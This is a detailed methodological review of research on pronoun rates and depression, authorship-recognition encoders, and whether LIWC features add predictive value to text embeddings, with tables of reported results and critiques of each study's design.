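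The figures for both speakers together have a different problem. A combined rate is an average of the two speakers' rates, weighted by how much each says. The combined gap of 0.68 points is larger than both the patients' gap (0.39) and the clinicians' gap (0.28), which is possible only if patients with depression do a much larger share of the talking than patients without it. To produce these averages, patients would need to supply roughly 7% of the words in visits without depression and 42% in visits with it. But across all visits, patients' speech averaged 1,034 of 2,374 tokens, or about 44%.

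The positive-tone figures are even harder to reconcile, because in visits without depression the category covers 13.20% of the patients' words but only 2.86% of the words in the combined transcripts. The two percentages evidently come from different calculations, so the patients' own figures are the safer evidence, despite their smaller t-statistic. Transcription errors add uncertainty. The software got 45% of words wrong when checked against a set of manual transcripts, although Chen and colleagues think this overstates the problem.

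### What else moves the rate

Genre affects pronoun use much more than depression does. Chung and Pennebaker report the percentage of words that are "I" in six kinds of text.

| Kind of text | "I" |
|---|---|
| Novels, lyrics, poems and newspapers | 1.04% |
| Blogs, bulletin boards and chat rooms | 2.57% |
| Neutral descriptions written for experiments | 2.63% |
| Conversations, interviews and speeches | 4.47% |
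| Diaries and personal stories | 5.35% |
| Essays about emotional events | 5.75% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is twelve times the gap between depressed and other patients in the primary-care study. If an interviewer asks some speakers about their feelings and others about their jobs, the questions alone could produce a larger pronoun difference than depression does.

The question people are asked can also determine whether the link with depression appears. Tackman and colleagues found it when people talked about personal matters, but not in impersonal tasks such as describing a picture. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (2026) reports a related result, that depressive symptoms were associated with the language of people's stories about negative events but not positive ones.

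A speaker's circumstances also affect pronoun use. In the spring of 2000, Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York, separated from his wife, learned that he had cancer and withdrew from a Senate race. The share of first-person singular pronouns at his press conferences rose from about 2% to over 7%. But distress doesn't always have this effect. Among more than 1,000 bloggers, the rate fell from 7.1% to 5.9% in the hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while "we" became more common. Chung and Pennebaker think a shared disaster turns people's attention towards others.

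Pronoun counts also depend on whom the text is about. Someone who spends an hour discussing their mother will say "she" often. Bucur, Podină and Dinu (2021), in *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media*, compared Reddit users who had reported a depression diagnosis with a control group. The depressed users used more first-person singular pronouns, but they also wrote more about boyfriends, parents and therapists, while the control group wrote more about Trump, the government and voting. The pronoun difference could come largely from these topics. Bucur and colleagues also measured "I" and "we" as shares of all first-person pronouns, so their finding that "we" became rarer as "I" became more common was inevitable.

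*Not Just Depressed* (Sekulić, Gjurković and Šnajder, 2018), a study of bipolar disorder, controlled for topic more carefully. It excluded comments from mental health forums and any comment that mentioned the disorder, then compared 3,488 users who reported having it with 3,931 others. First-person singular pronouns made up 5.84% of words in the bipolar group and 3.38% in the control group. The difference was significant in all nine topic categories, including sports and politics, so topic in this broad sense can't explain it. The way users were selected might explain at least part of it. Many people entered the bipolar group because they had written "I am diagnosed with bipolar" or something similar, and people who announce a diagnosis on Reddit are probably more willing than most to talk about themselves. The same concern applies to the depression data that Bucur and colleagues used.

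In languages that let speakers omit pronouns, such as Korean and Chinese, a count of "I" misses many sentences that are about the speaker. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant association between first-person singular pronouns and depression severity in Korean patients, although all of them had bipolar disorder, which may also have weakened the association. The pronouns were not important to the model in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* either. Depressed users of the Chinese platform Weibo often omitted the subject of a sentence, and Chinese speakers sometimes use a first-person pronoun to express closeness to the listener rather than to refer to themselves.

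### How much of a pronoun rate is chance

Even a person with perfectly stable habits will have a different pronoun rate in every text. Suppose that each word has the same probability p of being "I", independently of the others. The standard error of the rate in a text of n words is then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true rate of 5%, this gives the following values.

| Words in the text | Standard error (percentage points) | Texts with no "I" |
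|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 60% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 1.0 | practically none |

In a 20-word text, the standard error of the pronoun rate is almost as large as the rate. The true error is usually larger still, because pronouns come in clusters, as people talk about themselves for a while and then about something else.

As a result, measured pronoun rates depend on length even among people with identical habits. About 8% of 20-word texts would have a rate above 10%, but almost no 500-word texts would. A researcher who selects texts with the highest pronoun rates will therefore get mostly short ones. The average rate is 5% at every length, so an ordinary correlation between length and pronoun rate would be near zero and would not reveal the problem. The median does change with length, because more than half of 10-word texts contain no "I". A researcher using a test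 that compares ranks could then find a pronoun difference between two groups that differ only in how much they write.

Noise also weakens real correlations. If people's true rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and correlate with depression at 0.15, the expected correlation for measured rates is about 0.13 with 500 words per person but only 0.04 with 20 words. If an encoder's embeddings seem unrelated to pronoun rate in a collection of short posts, the cause may be noise in the measured rates rather than the encoder.

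If a patient in the primary-care study had a true rate of 6.6% and a transcript of 1,034 words, their measured rate would have a standard error of 0.8 points, twice the difference between the two groups. Pooling everything a person wrote reduces this error. A regression that models the counts directly also helps, because it gives longer texts more weight.

### From pronoun counts to pronoun vectors

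The invented sentences "I fixed the bike and I rode it to work" and "I lie awake and I think it will never end" each have ten words and two first-person singular pronouns, so LIWC scores both at 20%. But BERT gives "I" a different vector in each sentence, so an encoder can in principle distinguish two people who use "I" equally often but in different ways.

Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity*, tested whether this information helps. Their data were messages from 94 clients to their therapists on Talkspace, an online therapy service, and the clients' weekly PHQ-9 scores. They joined each client's messages from the week before a score and split long texts into pieces. The encoder was MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on Reddit posts about mental health. They averaged the last-layer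 vectors of "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine" into one vector per text. If a text had no "I", they added one at the beginning.

A simple classifier then predicted whether the client had scored at least 10. Ren and colleagues compared it with one that used BERT's CLS vector and others that used LIWC percentages. In a second version, they also trained BERT itself on the task.

| Input to the classifier | AUC, BERT unchanged | AUC, BERT trained on the task |
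|---|---|---|
| CLS vector | 0.509 | 0.636 |
| Average vector of "I" | 0.620 | 0.678 |
| Average vector of all five pronouns | 0.638 | 0.635 |
| LIWC first-person singular rate | 0.40 | – |
| All LIWC variables | 0.465 | – |

The pronoun vectors did better than every alternative without further training, but the CLS vector caught up once the models were trained further, and the remaining differences were not significant. The pronoun classifiers' predictions also correlated at about 0.20 with clients' separate reports of how hard it had been to sleep, compared with 0.03 for the LIWC pronoun rate.

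The LIWC classifier's AUC of 0.40 is worse than guessing, so it had learned a relationship that ran the other way in the test data. Across the whole dataset, clients with more severe depression did use more first-person pronouns, as in earlier research. But the average rate dipped around a depression score of 10, the cutoff Ren and colleagues used to separate depressed from non-depressed clients. The pronoun count might have scored higher with a different cutoff, so the gap between 0.638 and 0.40 probably overstates what the vectors add.

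The CLS vector was also a weak baseline, as it usually is before further training. The average vector of all the words would be a fairer comparison. Another useful control would be the average vector of "the" or "and", which also carries information from the surrounding words. If "the" predicted depression just as well, the pronoun vectors' advantage would come from averaging contextual vectors, not from how people refer to themselves. Ren and colleagues reported neither comparison.

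Averaging pronoun vectors does not entirely remove the effect of their count, because an average of 30 vectors varies less than an average of three. The mean-pooled embedding of a long text likewise varies less than that of a short one. A direct test would compare depressed clients with other clients who use pronouns at the same rate in texts of the same length. If the two groups' vectors still differed, the count could not explain the difference.

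The test set was also small, with 200 texts, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, or more when several texts come from one client. The significance tests compared five training runs on the same test texts, so they show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run, but not that it would hold for other clients. The training texts came from the same clients in earlier weeks, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising a client's style or usual subjects and predicting that the client was still as depressed as before.

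The primary-care study allows a broader comparison of counts and encoders on a larger sample. Using only the patients' words, a classifier on Sentence-BERT embeddings reached an AUC of 0.720, compared with 0.557 for one using all the LIWC features. The embeddings captured something that the counts missed, but not necessarily anything about pronouns. For example, a patient's mention of an antidepressant is a strong clue even if the patient uses "I" no differently. On the Facebook posts that Rai and colleagues studied, however, the readable features predicted depression slightly better than BERT in both groups.

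## Which cues let an encoder tell one writer from another?

Researchers can train an encoder to recognise authors without specifying which cues it should use. The resulting embeddings separate writers well, partly because people keep writing about the same subjects. Much of the separation remains when researchers hide the subject matter. Function words, punctuation and word choice all seem to contribute to what remains, but no short list of readable features accounts for it yet.

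### Training on authors

The training is contrastive, like the similarity training behind search models, but here two texts match if the same person wrote them. Each training example is a triplet. It consists of an anchor text a, a positive text p by the same author and a negative text n by someone else. If d is the distance between two embeddings, the triplet loss is

loss = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

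where α is a constant called the margin. Suppose the margin is 1, and the anchor is 3.0 away from the author's other text and 3.4 away from the stranger's. The loss is then 0.6, and training adjusts the network to pull the first pair together and push the second pair apart. Once the stranger's text is at least 1 further away than the author's own, the loss is 0 and the triplet has no more effect. Nothing in the formula refers to style. The network can lower the loss with anything that people repeat from one text to the next, whether that is a fondness for semicolons or stories about their dog.

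Rocca and Yarkoni (2022), in *Language as a fingerprint*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in this way on Reddit posts by more than 1.7 million users, each of whom had posted in at least five subreddits (Reddit's forums). Their paper prints the loss with the two distances swapped, which would reward the wrong behaviour, but their accuracy measure has them the right way round. They used the CLS vector from the last layer as the embedding. In one version the anchor was a single post, and in the other it was the average of up to ten posts. They tested whether the anchor lay closer to another post by its author than to a post by a random user, so guessing would be right half the time.

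| Encoder | One anchor post | Up to ten anchor posts |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec vectors | 61% | 63% |
| DistilBERT before author training | 68% | 74% |
| DistilBERT after author training | 84% | 93% |

Even before the author training, DistilBERT was right 68% of the time with a single post, so ordinary embeddings already separate writers to some extent.

### Longer posts and shared forums

To find out what the model had learned, Rocca and Yarkoni first sorted the results by the length of the anchor posts. They reasoned that a model relying on particular words or constructions should do worse on short posts, while one that had learned more abstract traits should not. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 96% across length bands with one anchor post, but only from 91% to 96% with up to ten. They concluded that training on several posts at once produces more robust representations of a person's language.

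A simpler explanation is that ten short posts contain about as much text as one long post, and more text makes almost any cue easier to detect. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023; latest version September 2026) reports that in a German benchmark, the F1 score for judging whether two texts share an author rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900. Since more text makes topic as easy to pick up as style, the length split can't separate the two.

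Sorting by the anchor's length also doesn't rule out length itself as a cue. People who write long posts will often supply both a long anchor and a long positive, while the negative, a random stranger's post, is probably shorter. A better test would use negatives of the same length as the positives.

The second split divided triplets by whether the positive came from the same subreddit as at least one anchor post.

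| Model | No shared subreddit | Shared subreddit |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor, before author training | 66% | 80% |
| One anchor, after author training | 83% | 92% |
| Up to ten anchors, before author training | 71% | 76% |
| Up to ten anchors, after author training | 91% | 95% |

A model that only matched forum topics would do badly in the first column, and the trained models clearly don't. Rocca and Yarkoni add that the gap between the columns was much larger before training, but this is true only with one anchor, where the gap shrank from 14 points to 9. With ten anchors, it shrank from 5 to 4. Even after training, the single-anchor model's error rate is about twice as high without a shared subreddit (17%) as with one (8%).

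Different subreddits can also cover similar topics. Someone might ask about a phone in one forum and recommend an app in another, while the random stranger writes about neither. The 83% therefore probably includes some recognition by topic. Rocca and Yarkoni also predicted whether users had ever posted in each of 30 popular subreddits, using only their posts elsewhere. The author-trained embeddings did better than the ordinary ones on all 30, including a forum for the video game Rocket League, so they evidently contain information about people's interests as well as their habits of expression.

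Taking the negative text, the one by a different writer, from the same conversation controls for topic much more strictly. Wang's survey describes an experiment by Anna Wegmann and colleagues with a Reddit encoder whose training did not control for topic. Its AUC was 0.79 when the negative text could come from anywhere and 0.58 when it came from the same conversation, so much of its apparent ability to recognize authors was recognition of topic.

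Training data can determine whether a model learns style at all. The survey also covers an experiment with parallel Bible translations, which have the same content in different wording. A classifier trained on texts whose content gave away the right answer scored 94.9% on similar texts but 55.3% on texts where content didn't help, and guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on texts where content didn't help scored about 87% on both kinds of text. Both classifiers had stylistic cues available, but the first could get the answer more easily from content.

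Rocca and Yarkoni also looked for cues in the network's attention weights. They compared the average weight between each word and the CLS token before and after author training. In the single-anchor model, the 50 words with the largest increases included "husband", "boyfriend" and "army", which they link to gender, age and politics. The list for the ten-anchor model included "suicidal", "gambling" and "worthless", which they see as possible signs of mental health or personality.

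This evidence is only suggestive. The first list also contains "dashboard", "linux" and "albuquerque", and the second "sponge", "tents" and "brass", so the themes depend on which words one notices. Neither list contains a pronoun. A higher attention weight also doesn't show that a word had more effect on the embedding. The paper treats the CLS token as the key and the word as the query. Taken literally, this measures how much each word draws from the CLS token, but the relevant quantity is how much the CLS token draws from each word. Rocca and Yarkoni call the interpretation qualitative and say it needs systematic testing.

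### Hiding the content words

A more direct way to separate style from topic is to hide the words that carry the topic. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) did this in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* with UAR, an encoder trained to recognize authors. Given 16 consecutive Reddit comments, 16 Amazon reviews or 16 paragraphs of fan fiction, UAR had to find more writing by the same person in a large collection.

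Wang and colleagues trained encoders on texts with some words masked and tested them on ordinary texts. The lighter masking hid every noun, so that "The old dog barked at her" would become "The old ___ barked at her". The stronger masking also hid main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, leaving "The ___ ___ ___ at her", and removed nearly half of all tokens.

Hiding nouns changed the rankings very little, and even the stronger version of this masking usually caused only a small loss. For encoders trained on fan fiction, hiding nouns improved the results on all three kinds of text. About 35% of the nouns in fan fiction are proper nouns, compared with 22% on Reddit, so an encoder trained on the full text can learn to recognise authors by their characters' names.

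The experiment shows that the remaining words contain enough information to recognise many authors, but not that an encoder trained on full texts ignores the hidden words. In a comparison by Zhu and Jurgens, reported in Wang's survey, an encoder trained on full texts had an F1 score of 0.831 on Amazon reviews. The score was 0.786 with content words masked and 0.795 with only content words. The two sets of words provide overlapping information, so the small loss from removing one is weak evidence of how much the full model uses it.

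Content words also carry style, as when one reviewer writes "great" and another writes "terrific". Masking also leaves some content in place. In the example, "her" still shows that the sentence is about a woman or girl. Wang and colleagues accept that their masked texts probably still convey a little of the topic, and doubt that anyone can remove all of it without damaging the style.

They also tried the reverse, using a language model to reword the query texts while keeping their meaning. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. On Reddit, it fell from 0.263 to 0.026 for UAR and from 0.043 to 0.026 for Sentence-BERT. On Amazon, it fell from 0.266 to 0.025 for UAR and from 0.165 to 0.069 for Sentence-BERT. UAR evidently depends far more on wording than Sentence-BERT, a general similarity model, does.

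The drop may exaggerate UAR's dependence on style, though. A paraphrased text has the paraphraser's style, so an encoder that is sensitive to style will move it closer to texts by people who write like the paraphraser. The embedding could still contain topical information that doesn't outweigh this shift.

Wang and colleagues found larger drops for encoders trained on more authors: 0.169 with about 100,000 authors, 0.237 with a million and 0.261 with five million. They suggest that better attribution comes partly from greater sensitivity to style. But the encoders trained on more authors also started from higher scores, and each encoder lost about 90% of its original score, so these figures are weak evidence that sensitivity to style increased.

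### Function words alone

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tested function words and content words separately, using small GPT-2 models rather than an encoder. For each of eight authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, they trained one model from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of that author's books. They then measured how well each model predicted the next token in books left out of its training. With the full text, the model trained on that book's author always made the best predictions.

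They repeated this with three altered versions of the texts, replacing every content word with a single placeholder in the first, every function word with a single placeholder in the second, and every word with its part of speech in the third. The table shows the number of authors whose own books the models reliably predicted better than other people's.

| Text available to the models | Authors |
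|---|---|
| Full text | 8 of 8 |
| Content words only | 6 of 8 |
| Function words only | 5 of 8 |
| Parts of speech only | 3 of 8 |

Function words alone revealed a pattern for five authors. The difference between content and function words was not significant (p = 0.10), so the counts of six and five are not enough to conclude that vocabulary matters more. The function-word texts also preserve the position of each function word, with placeholders in between, so they contain more information than a LIWC percentage.

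Part of speech may have done badly because training ended before the models learned much about an author's grammar. Stropkay and colleagues stopped training when the average prediction loss fell to 3.0. If they applied the same rule to all the altered texts, the part-of-speech models may have needed to learn little more than how common each tag is to reach that threshold, since random guessing among about 45 tags already gives a loss of about 3.8.

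Function words can also vary with topic. Wang's survey cites a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek newspaper writers, in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. When a classifier used only 22 measures chosen to be topic-neutral, its accuracy at telling culture articles from politics articles fell from 79.5% to 49%, but its accuracy at identifying the writer fell only from 96% to 93%. The study covers just two writers, but it shows that some readable features can distinguish people without distinguishing topics.

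### Equal features, unequal encoders

Finding such features in an author-trained encoder doesn't show that they explain its success. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) compared encoders that had the same starting model, training data and loss. Given a passage from an academic paper, the task was to find other papers by the same team of authors among papers from the same field. One encoder scored each pair of passages by the cosine similarity of their mean-pooled token vectors. Another used late interaction, which matches each token vector in one passage with the most similar one in the other and adds up the similarities.

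The feature columns below show the best R² across all layers for linear probes trained to predict each readable feature. E5, a search encoder not trained to distinguish authors, is the control. Recall is the share of matching passages that appear in the first 20 results.

| Encoder | Word length | Frequency of "we" | Frequency of "the" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.575 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 12.1% |
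| Late interaction | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 48.5% |
| E5 | 0.576 | 0.493 | 0.496 | 16.7% |

The features are equally easy to decode from all three encoders, but recall differs fourfold. The author-trained encoder with mean pooling did worse than E5, which had no such training. A researcher who probed only the late-interaction encoder could easily have credited its success to word length and "we". Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to how the scoring method uses the information, and their interventions inside the encoders support this. But the probes covered only nine feature categories, so the better encoder might also have learned cues they didn't test.

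Other models may use a different mix of cues. Wang's survey summarises a probing study by Hicke and Mimno of a version of Llama, Meta's language model, trained to recognise 27 literary authors. The model relied on word order, pronoun use and the choice of words in context. It had also memorised some of the texts, so it could identify their authors without relying on general patterns of style.

### Style and the spread of embeddings

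Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, asked how much style affects general encoders, which are not trained to recognise authors. They used two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's three-line news items cover many topics in one style. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then rewrote the Queneau texts in Fénéon's style and the Fénéon texts in Queneau's styles. This gave four sets of 73 texts, covering each combination of one or many topics with one or many styles. For the English versions of the original texts, they used published translations.

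For each of 12 encoders, Icard and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, which can distort distances, and then measured how far those in each set lay from the set's centre. For nine encoders in French and 11 in English, the embeddings were more spread out when the topic varied than when the style varied. The effect of style was less consistent. In French, the texts telling the bus story in many styles were on average more spread out than the uniform rewrites, but in English they were less spread out.

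To see which features might be responsible, the researchers paired originals of the bus story with rewrites, then correlated the difference in distance from the centre with the difference in each feature.

| Feature | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and readability indexes | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Function words | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Punctuation | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The correlations have the same signs in both languages, but Queneau's originals contained more function words and punctuation than the rewrites in French, and less of both in English. Given the negative correlations, the originals should be less spread out than the rewrites in French and more spread out in English. The average results were the opposite in both languages. Function words may help explain which individual texts lie far from the centre, but they can't explain why one set is more spread out than the other.

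Icard and colleagues suggest that translation reduced the stylistic differences in English, but part of the contrast between the languages could come from the prompts. The English prompt limited GPT-4o's retelling of the bus story to fewer than 30 words and at most three sentences, while the French prompt set no limit. Many complexity indexes depend on length, and percentages from such short texts are noisy. The weaker correlations may also be due to chance, because Icard and colleagues seem to have compared every original with every rewrite, which gives 5,329 pairs from only 146 separate texts.

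### Describing regions of an author space

All of these comparisons begin with features chosen in advance. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) began with the embeddings instead. They averaged each author's embeddings and grouped similar authors into clusters. They had a language model describe the style of every training text and merged similar descriptions into 1,470 features, such as "passive voice" and "mathematical equations". They assigned each cluster the features that were unusually common in its texts. To explain a new text, the method finds the nearest clusters and lists their features.

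To check how well the clusters represent the original space, they described each text only by its cosines with the cluster centres. Similarities between texts in this space correlated at 0.79 with the encoder's similarities. For spaces built from two existing lists of style features, with 18 and 57 entries, the correlations were between 0.23 and 0.56. For one of the two encoders tested, both lists gave lower correlations than randomly chosen points. This suggests that existing lists miss much of what separates authors in such a space.

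The 0.79 is calculated only from the cluster centres, so it would be the same if the 1,470 descriptions were attached to the wrong clusters. Alshomary and colleagues tested the descriptions separately by asking three people to rate how well the descriptions fitted 40 new texts, on a scale from 1 to 3. Descriptions from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41 and those from the least similar cluster 2.10, a rather small difference.

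The descriptions seemed to help people identify authors. Four people were each asked to pick which of three texts had the same author as a given text. On tasks the encoder solved, their average accuracy was 57% without descriptions and 77% with them, although there were only 40 tasks in all. On tasks the encoder got wrong, people also failed, with or without descriptions.

*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) turned the approach into an interactive tool that shows authors as points on a two-dimensional map. When users zoom in on a region, GPT-4o describes the style that up to ten authors there share, and a program called Gram2Vec lists their most frequent grammatical features. The tool can highlight both kinds of feature in the texts. Gram2Vec computes its features by a stated rule, so they are easier to check than GPT-4o's descriptions.

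In a test with three graduate students, the features they considered relevant overlapped by 38% when they used IXAM and by 3% when they used fixed cluster descriptions. They also became less confident when the encoder's answer was wrong, but they were no better overall at spotting wrong answers. All three used the fixed descriptions first, and then one of IXAM's developers demonstrated it to them, which may have influenced their ratings.

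The paper's example shows how such an explanation can mislead. The encoder matches an unknown Reddit user with one of three candidates, and the tool attributes their similarity to exclamation marks, expressions of uncertainty, direct address and quotation. But the two also both write about programming and phone apps, while the other candidates write about topics such as music, graphics cards and racism. The explanation omits this because the tool prompts GPT-4o only about style. Its developers acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful, and propose editing the texts to see whether the prediction changes. Here, one could remove the exclamation marks from the matching candidate's posts, or keep them and change the subject.

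## If adding LIWC features does not improve prediction, has the encoder already learned them?

Adding LIWC features may fail to improve prediction because the encoder has already learned them, they carry no information about the label, the study is too small to detect what they add, or the classifier cannot use them. Two recent studies found no reliable gain from adding LIWC to embeddings, but neither shows that the encoder had learned the LIWC categories. A third found gains for some personality traits, but only in a single run.

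### What a missing gain can mean

To find out whether readable features f add anything to an embedding x, researchers train one classifier on the embedding alone and another on both together. They then compute

gain = Perf([x; f]) − Perf([x])

where Perf is performance on new texts and [x; f] is the embedding and the features placed end to end. If the gain is about zero, they often conclude that the embedding already contains the features.

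A gain of zero means only that the features don't help this classifier predict this label once it has the embedding. If pronoun rate is unrelated to depression in some collection, adding it can't help, whatever the embedding contains. Pronoun rate may also add nothing because the embedding has better evidence of depression. For example, an embedding that records which patients mention an antidepressant could make pronoun rate unnecessary, even if no probe could recover the rate from that embedding.

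A feature can also add entirely new information but improve prediction too little to notice. Among the primary-care patients discussed earlier, the difference in pronoun rate corresponded to an AUC of about 0.56. Suppose an embedding gives an AUC of 0.82 and pronoun rate is independent of the embedding's score within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, the two AUCs correspond to gaps between the groups of 1.29 and 0.22 standard deviations. The best combination has a gap of √(1.29² + 0.22²) = 1.31, which gives an AUC of 0.823, and most studies would report that gain of 0.003 as no improvement.

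Every added feature also gives the classifier another weight to estimate. With 100 LIWC categories and 150 people, errors in those weights can easily hurt prediction more than the features help, so performance may fall even though the features are informative.

### Personality in Reddit posts

In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) inferred that LIWC features were redundant with the embeddings. They used PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts by people who had also posted their personality test results. After filtering, 935,102 posts remained, averaging 90 words, from a pool of 1,568 users. The labels were the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

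For each trait, they trained a neural network to predict whether a post's author scored above or below the median. The network received an embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 133 readable features (119 from LIWC, the rest measuring emotion and sentiment), or both. The table shows the AUCs.

| Input to the network | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
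|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Embedding alone | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Embedding and all features | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Embedding and selected features | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Because the features brought no improvement, Maharjan and colleagues suggest that embeddings "inherently capture key linguistic features".

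The third row is a reason for doubt, because adding all the features lowered the AUC by 0.17 to 0.20, to about the level of the features alone. Redundancy can't explain this, since a network that gave the redundant features no weight would have stayed at about 0.82. Something evidently stopped the network from using the embedding once the features were present. Scale may be the cause. OpenAI's embeddings have a norm of 1, so each of their 1,536 numbers is typically about 0.026 in size, while a standardised feature is typically about 1. Unless the embedding is rescaled too, the features will dominate the input.

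The last row is more informative. For it, the researchers dropped features that hardly varied or that correlated strongly with others, and ranked the rest by how much information they carried about the trait. If features with an AUC of 0.65 were independent of the embedding's evidence, combining the two should give an AUC of about 0.84. The combination never did better than the embedding alone, which suggests some overlap. But the AUC for extraversion fell from 0.83 to 0.80, so the network may still have had trouble with the combined input.

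### What the correlation of 0.40 measures

The paper also reports that agreeableness "correlates" with pronoun usage at 0.40. This figure is a correlation between a LIWC category and part of the embedding, so it does not show that agreeable people use more pronouns.

Maharjan and colleagues first chose LIWC features for each trait using a lasso regression, which sets the weights of less useful features to zero. They then applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of the test posts. This replaces the original dimensions with components, which are directions ordered by how much the embeddings vary along them. Finally, they correlated the top 12 features for each trait with the top 12 components. Among the features chosen for agreeableness, "he" and "she" words had the highest correlation, at 0.40. They used the agreeableness scores to help choose the features, but not to calculate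 the correlation.

The other correlations have the same meaning. The 0.63 correlation for neuroticism is between words about politics and a component, and probably arises because some Reddit posts are about politics and most aren't. The leading components should pick up such large differences in topic.

These results are evidence that the embedding contains some information about the categories. A correlation of 0.40 means that "he" and "she" words account for 16% of the variance in one component, but it doesn't measure how accurately the whole embedding could predict their rate. A decoding probe would measure that. The correlations also don't show that the network used this information to predict personality.

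### Recognising the person instead of the trait

A more serious problem is that the network may have learned to recognise users. Every post was labelled with its author's trait scores, and Maharjan and colleagues treated each post as an independent sample. They split the posts 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, and they describe no step to keep each user's posts in the same set.

Users average about 600 posts each. A random split would put roughly 480 of these in the training set and 60 in the test set, so nearly every test post would come from someone whose other posts, with the same labels, were in the training set. *Personality Latents* (2026), another study of PANDORA, used a version of the data without user names. No two people in it had the same combination of five trait scores, so the study used these labels to group the posts by person.

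The experiments on authorship showed that even an encoder without author training often provides enough information to tell whether two posts have the same author. The network doesn't have to identify users exactly to benefit from this information. If a user with a high openness score posts every day about the same video game, the network can make many correct predictions by associating that game with high openness.

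Other researchers avoid this by splitting the data by person. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) kept all of a user's posts on one side of each split, because those posts share a writing style, a vocabulary and the outcome being predicted. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) did the same with 286,994 posts and checked that no author appeared in two sets.

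An overlapping team later tested the same OpenAI encoder on data where this problem can't arise. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) used one transcript of about 15 minutes of speech from each of 518 adults. The correlations between trait scores predicted from the embeddings and the actual scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.12. For comparison, an AUC of 0.82 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.54 with a high-or-low label.

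The drop fits the suspicion that the Reddit network recognised people, but it could have other causes. Zhu and colleagues had only about 400 people to train on and 100 to test on, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. They also used a ten-item questionnaire, which gives less reliable scores than a long one.

If much of the 0.82 came from recognising writers, we can learn little about personality from the lack of improvement. It is hard to recognise a writer from the LIWC percentages of a 90-word post, so these would add little to an embedding that already recognises writers well, whether or not the embedding contains the LIWC categories.

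### Replacing LIWC with substitutes

Yeh and colleagues designed a more careful test called controlled substitution. They added LIWC features to depression classifiers, then replaced them with altered versions that each lacked one of the original features' properties. They used five collections of recorded speech with transcripts.

| Collection | Language and setting | People | Depressed | Median tokens |
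|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 189 | 56 | 1,293 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 275 | 66 | 849 |
| EATD | Chinese, speaking tasks | 162 | 30 | 68 |
| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | 52 | 23 | 641 |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 99 | 85 | 1,855 |

The researchers represented each person with a single vector. They trained on four fifths of the people and tested on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in a test set, and repeated this ten times. They averaged the results of two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

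They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. A program that labeled everyone in PDCH as depressed would score only 0.46.

They added LIWC to two main sets of vectors. The first combined Sentence-BERT embeddings of the transcript, vectors from the speech encoder XLSR-53, and 91 numbers computed from the speech vectors. The second came from WhiSPA, a speech encoder trained to align with the meaning and psychological content of what people say. They did not train any of the encoders further for the task.

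The experiment also tested three substitutes for the intact LIWC percentages. The rotated version used principal component analysis to replace the categories with mixtures of them. It kept nearly all the information, but the classifier no longer had a separate column for, say, anger words. Comparing it with intact LIWC tests whether having the original columns matters.

The shuffled version gave each person someone else's real LIWC profile. This preserves the correlations between categories, but the profile no longer describes the person. If the intact LIWC features predict better than the shuffled ones, the classifier must be using information about the individual.

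The random version draws each value separately from the values its category takes in the training data. This also breaks the correlations between categories, so a profile might combine a high rate of "I" with a pronoun rate of zero. The random version controls for the effect of simply adding columns with realistic numbers.

The table shows how much higher or lower macro-F1 was with intact LIWC than with each alternative.

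| Alternative | Text and speech vectors | WhiSPA vectors |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated LIWC | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Shuffled LIWC | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random LIWC | +0.006 | −0.003 |

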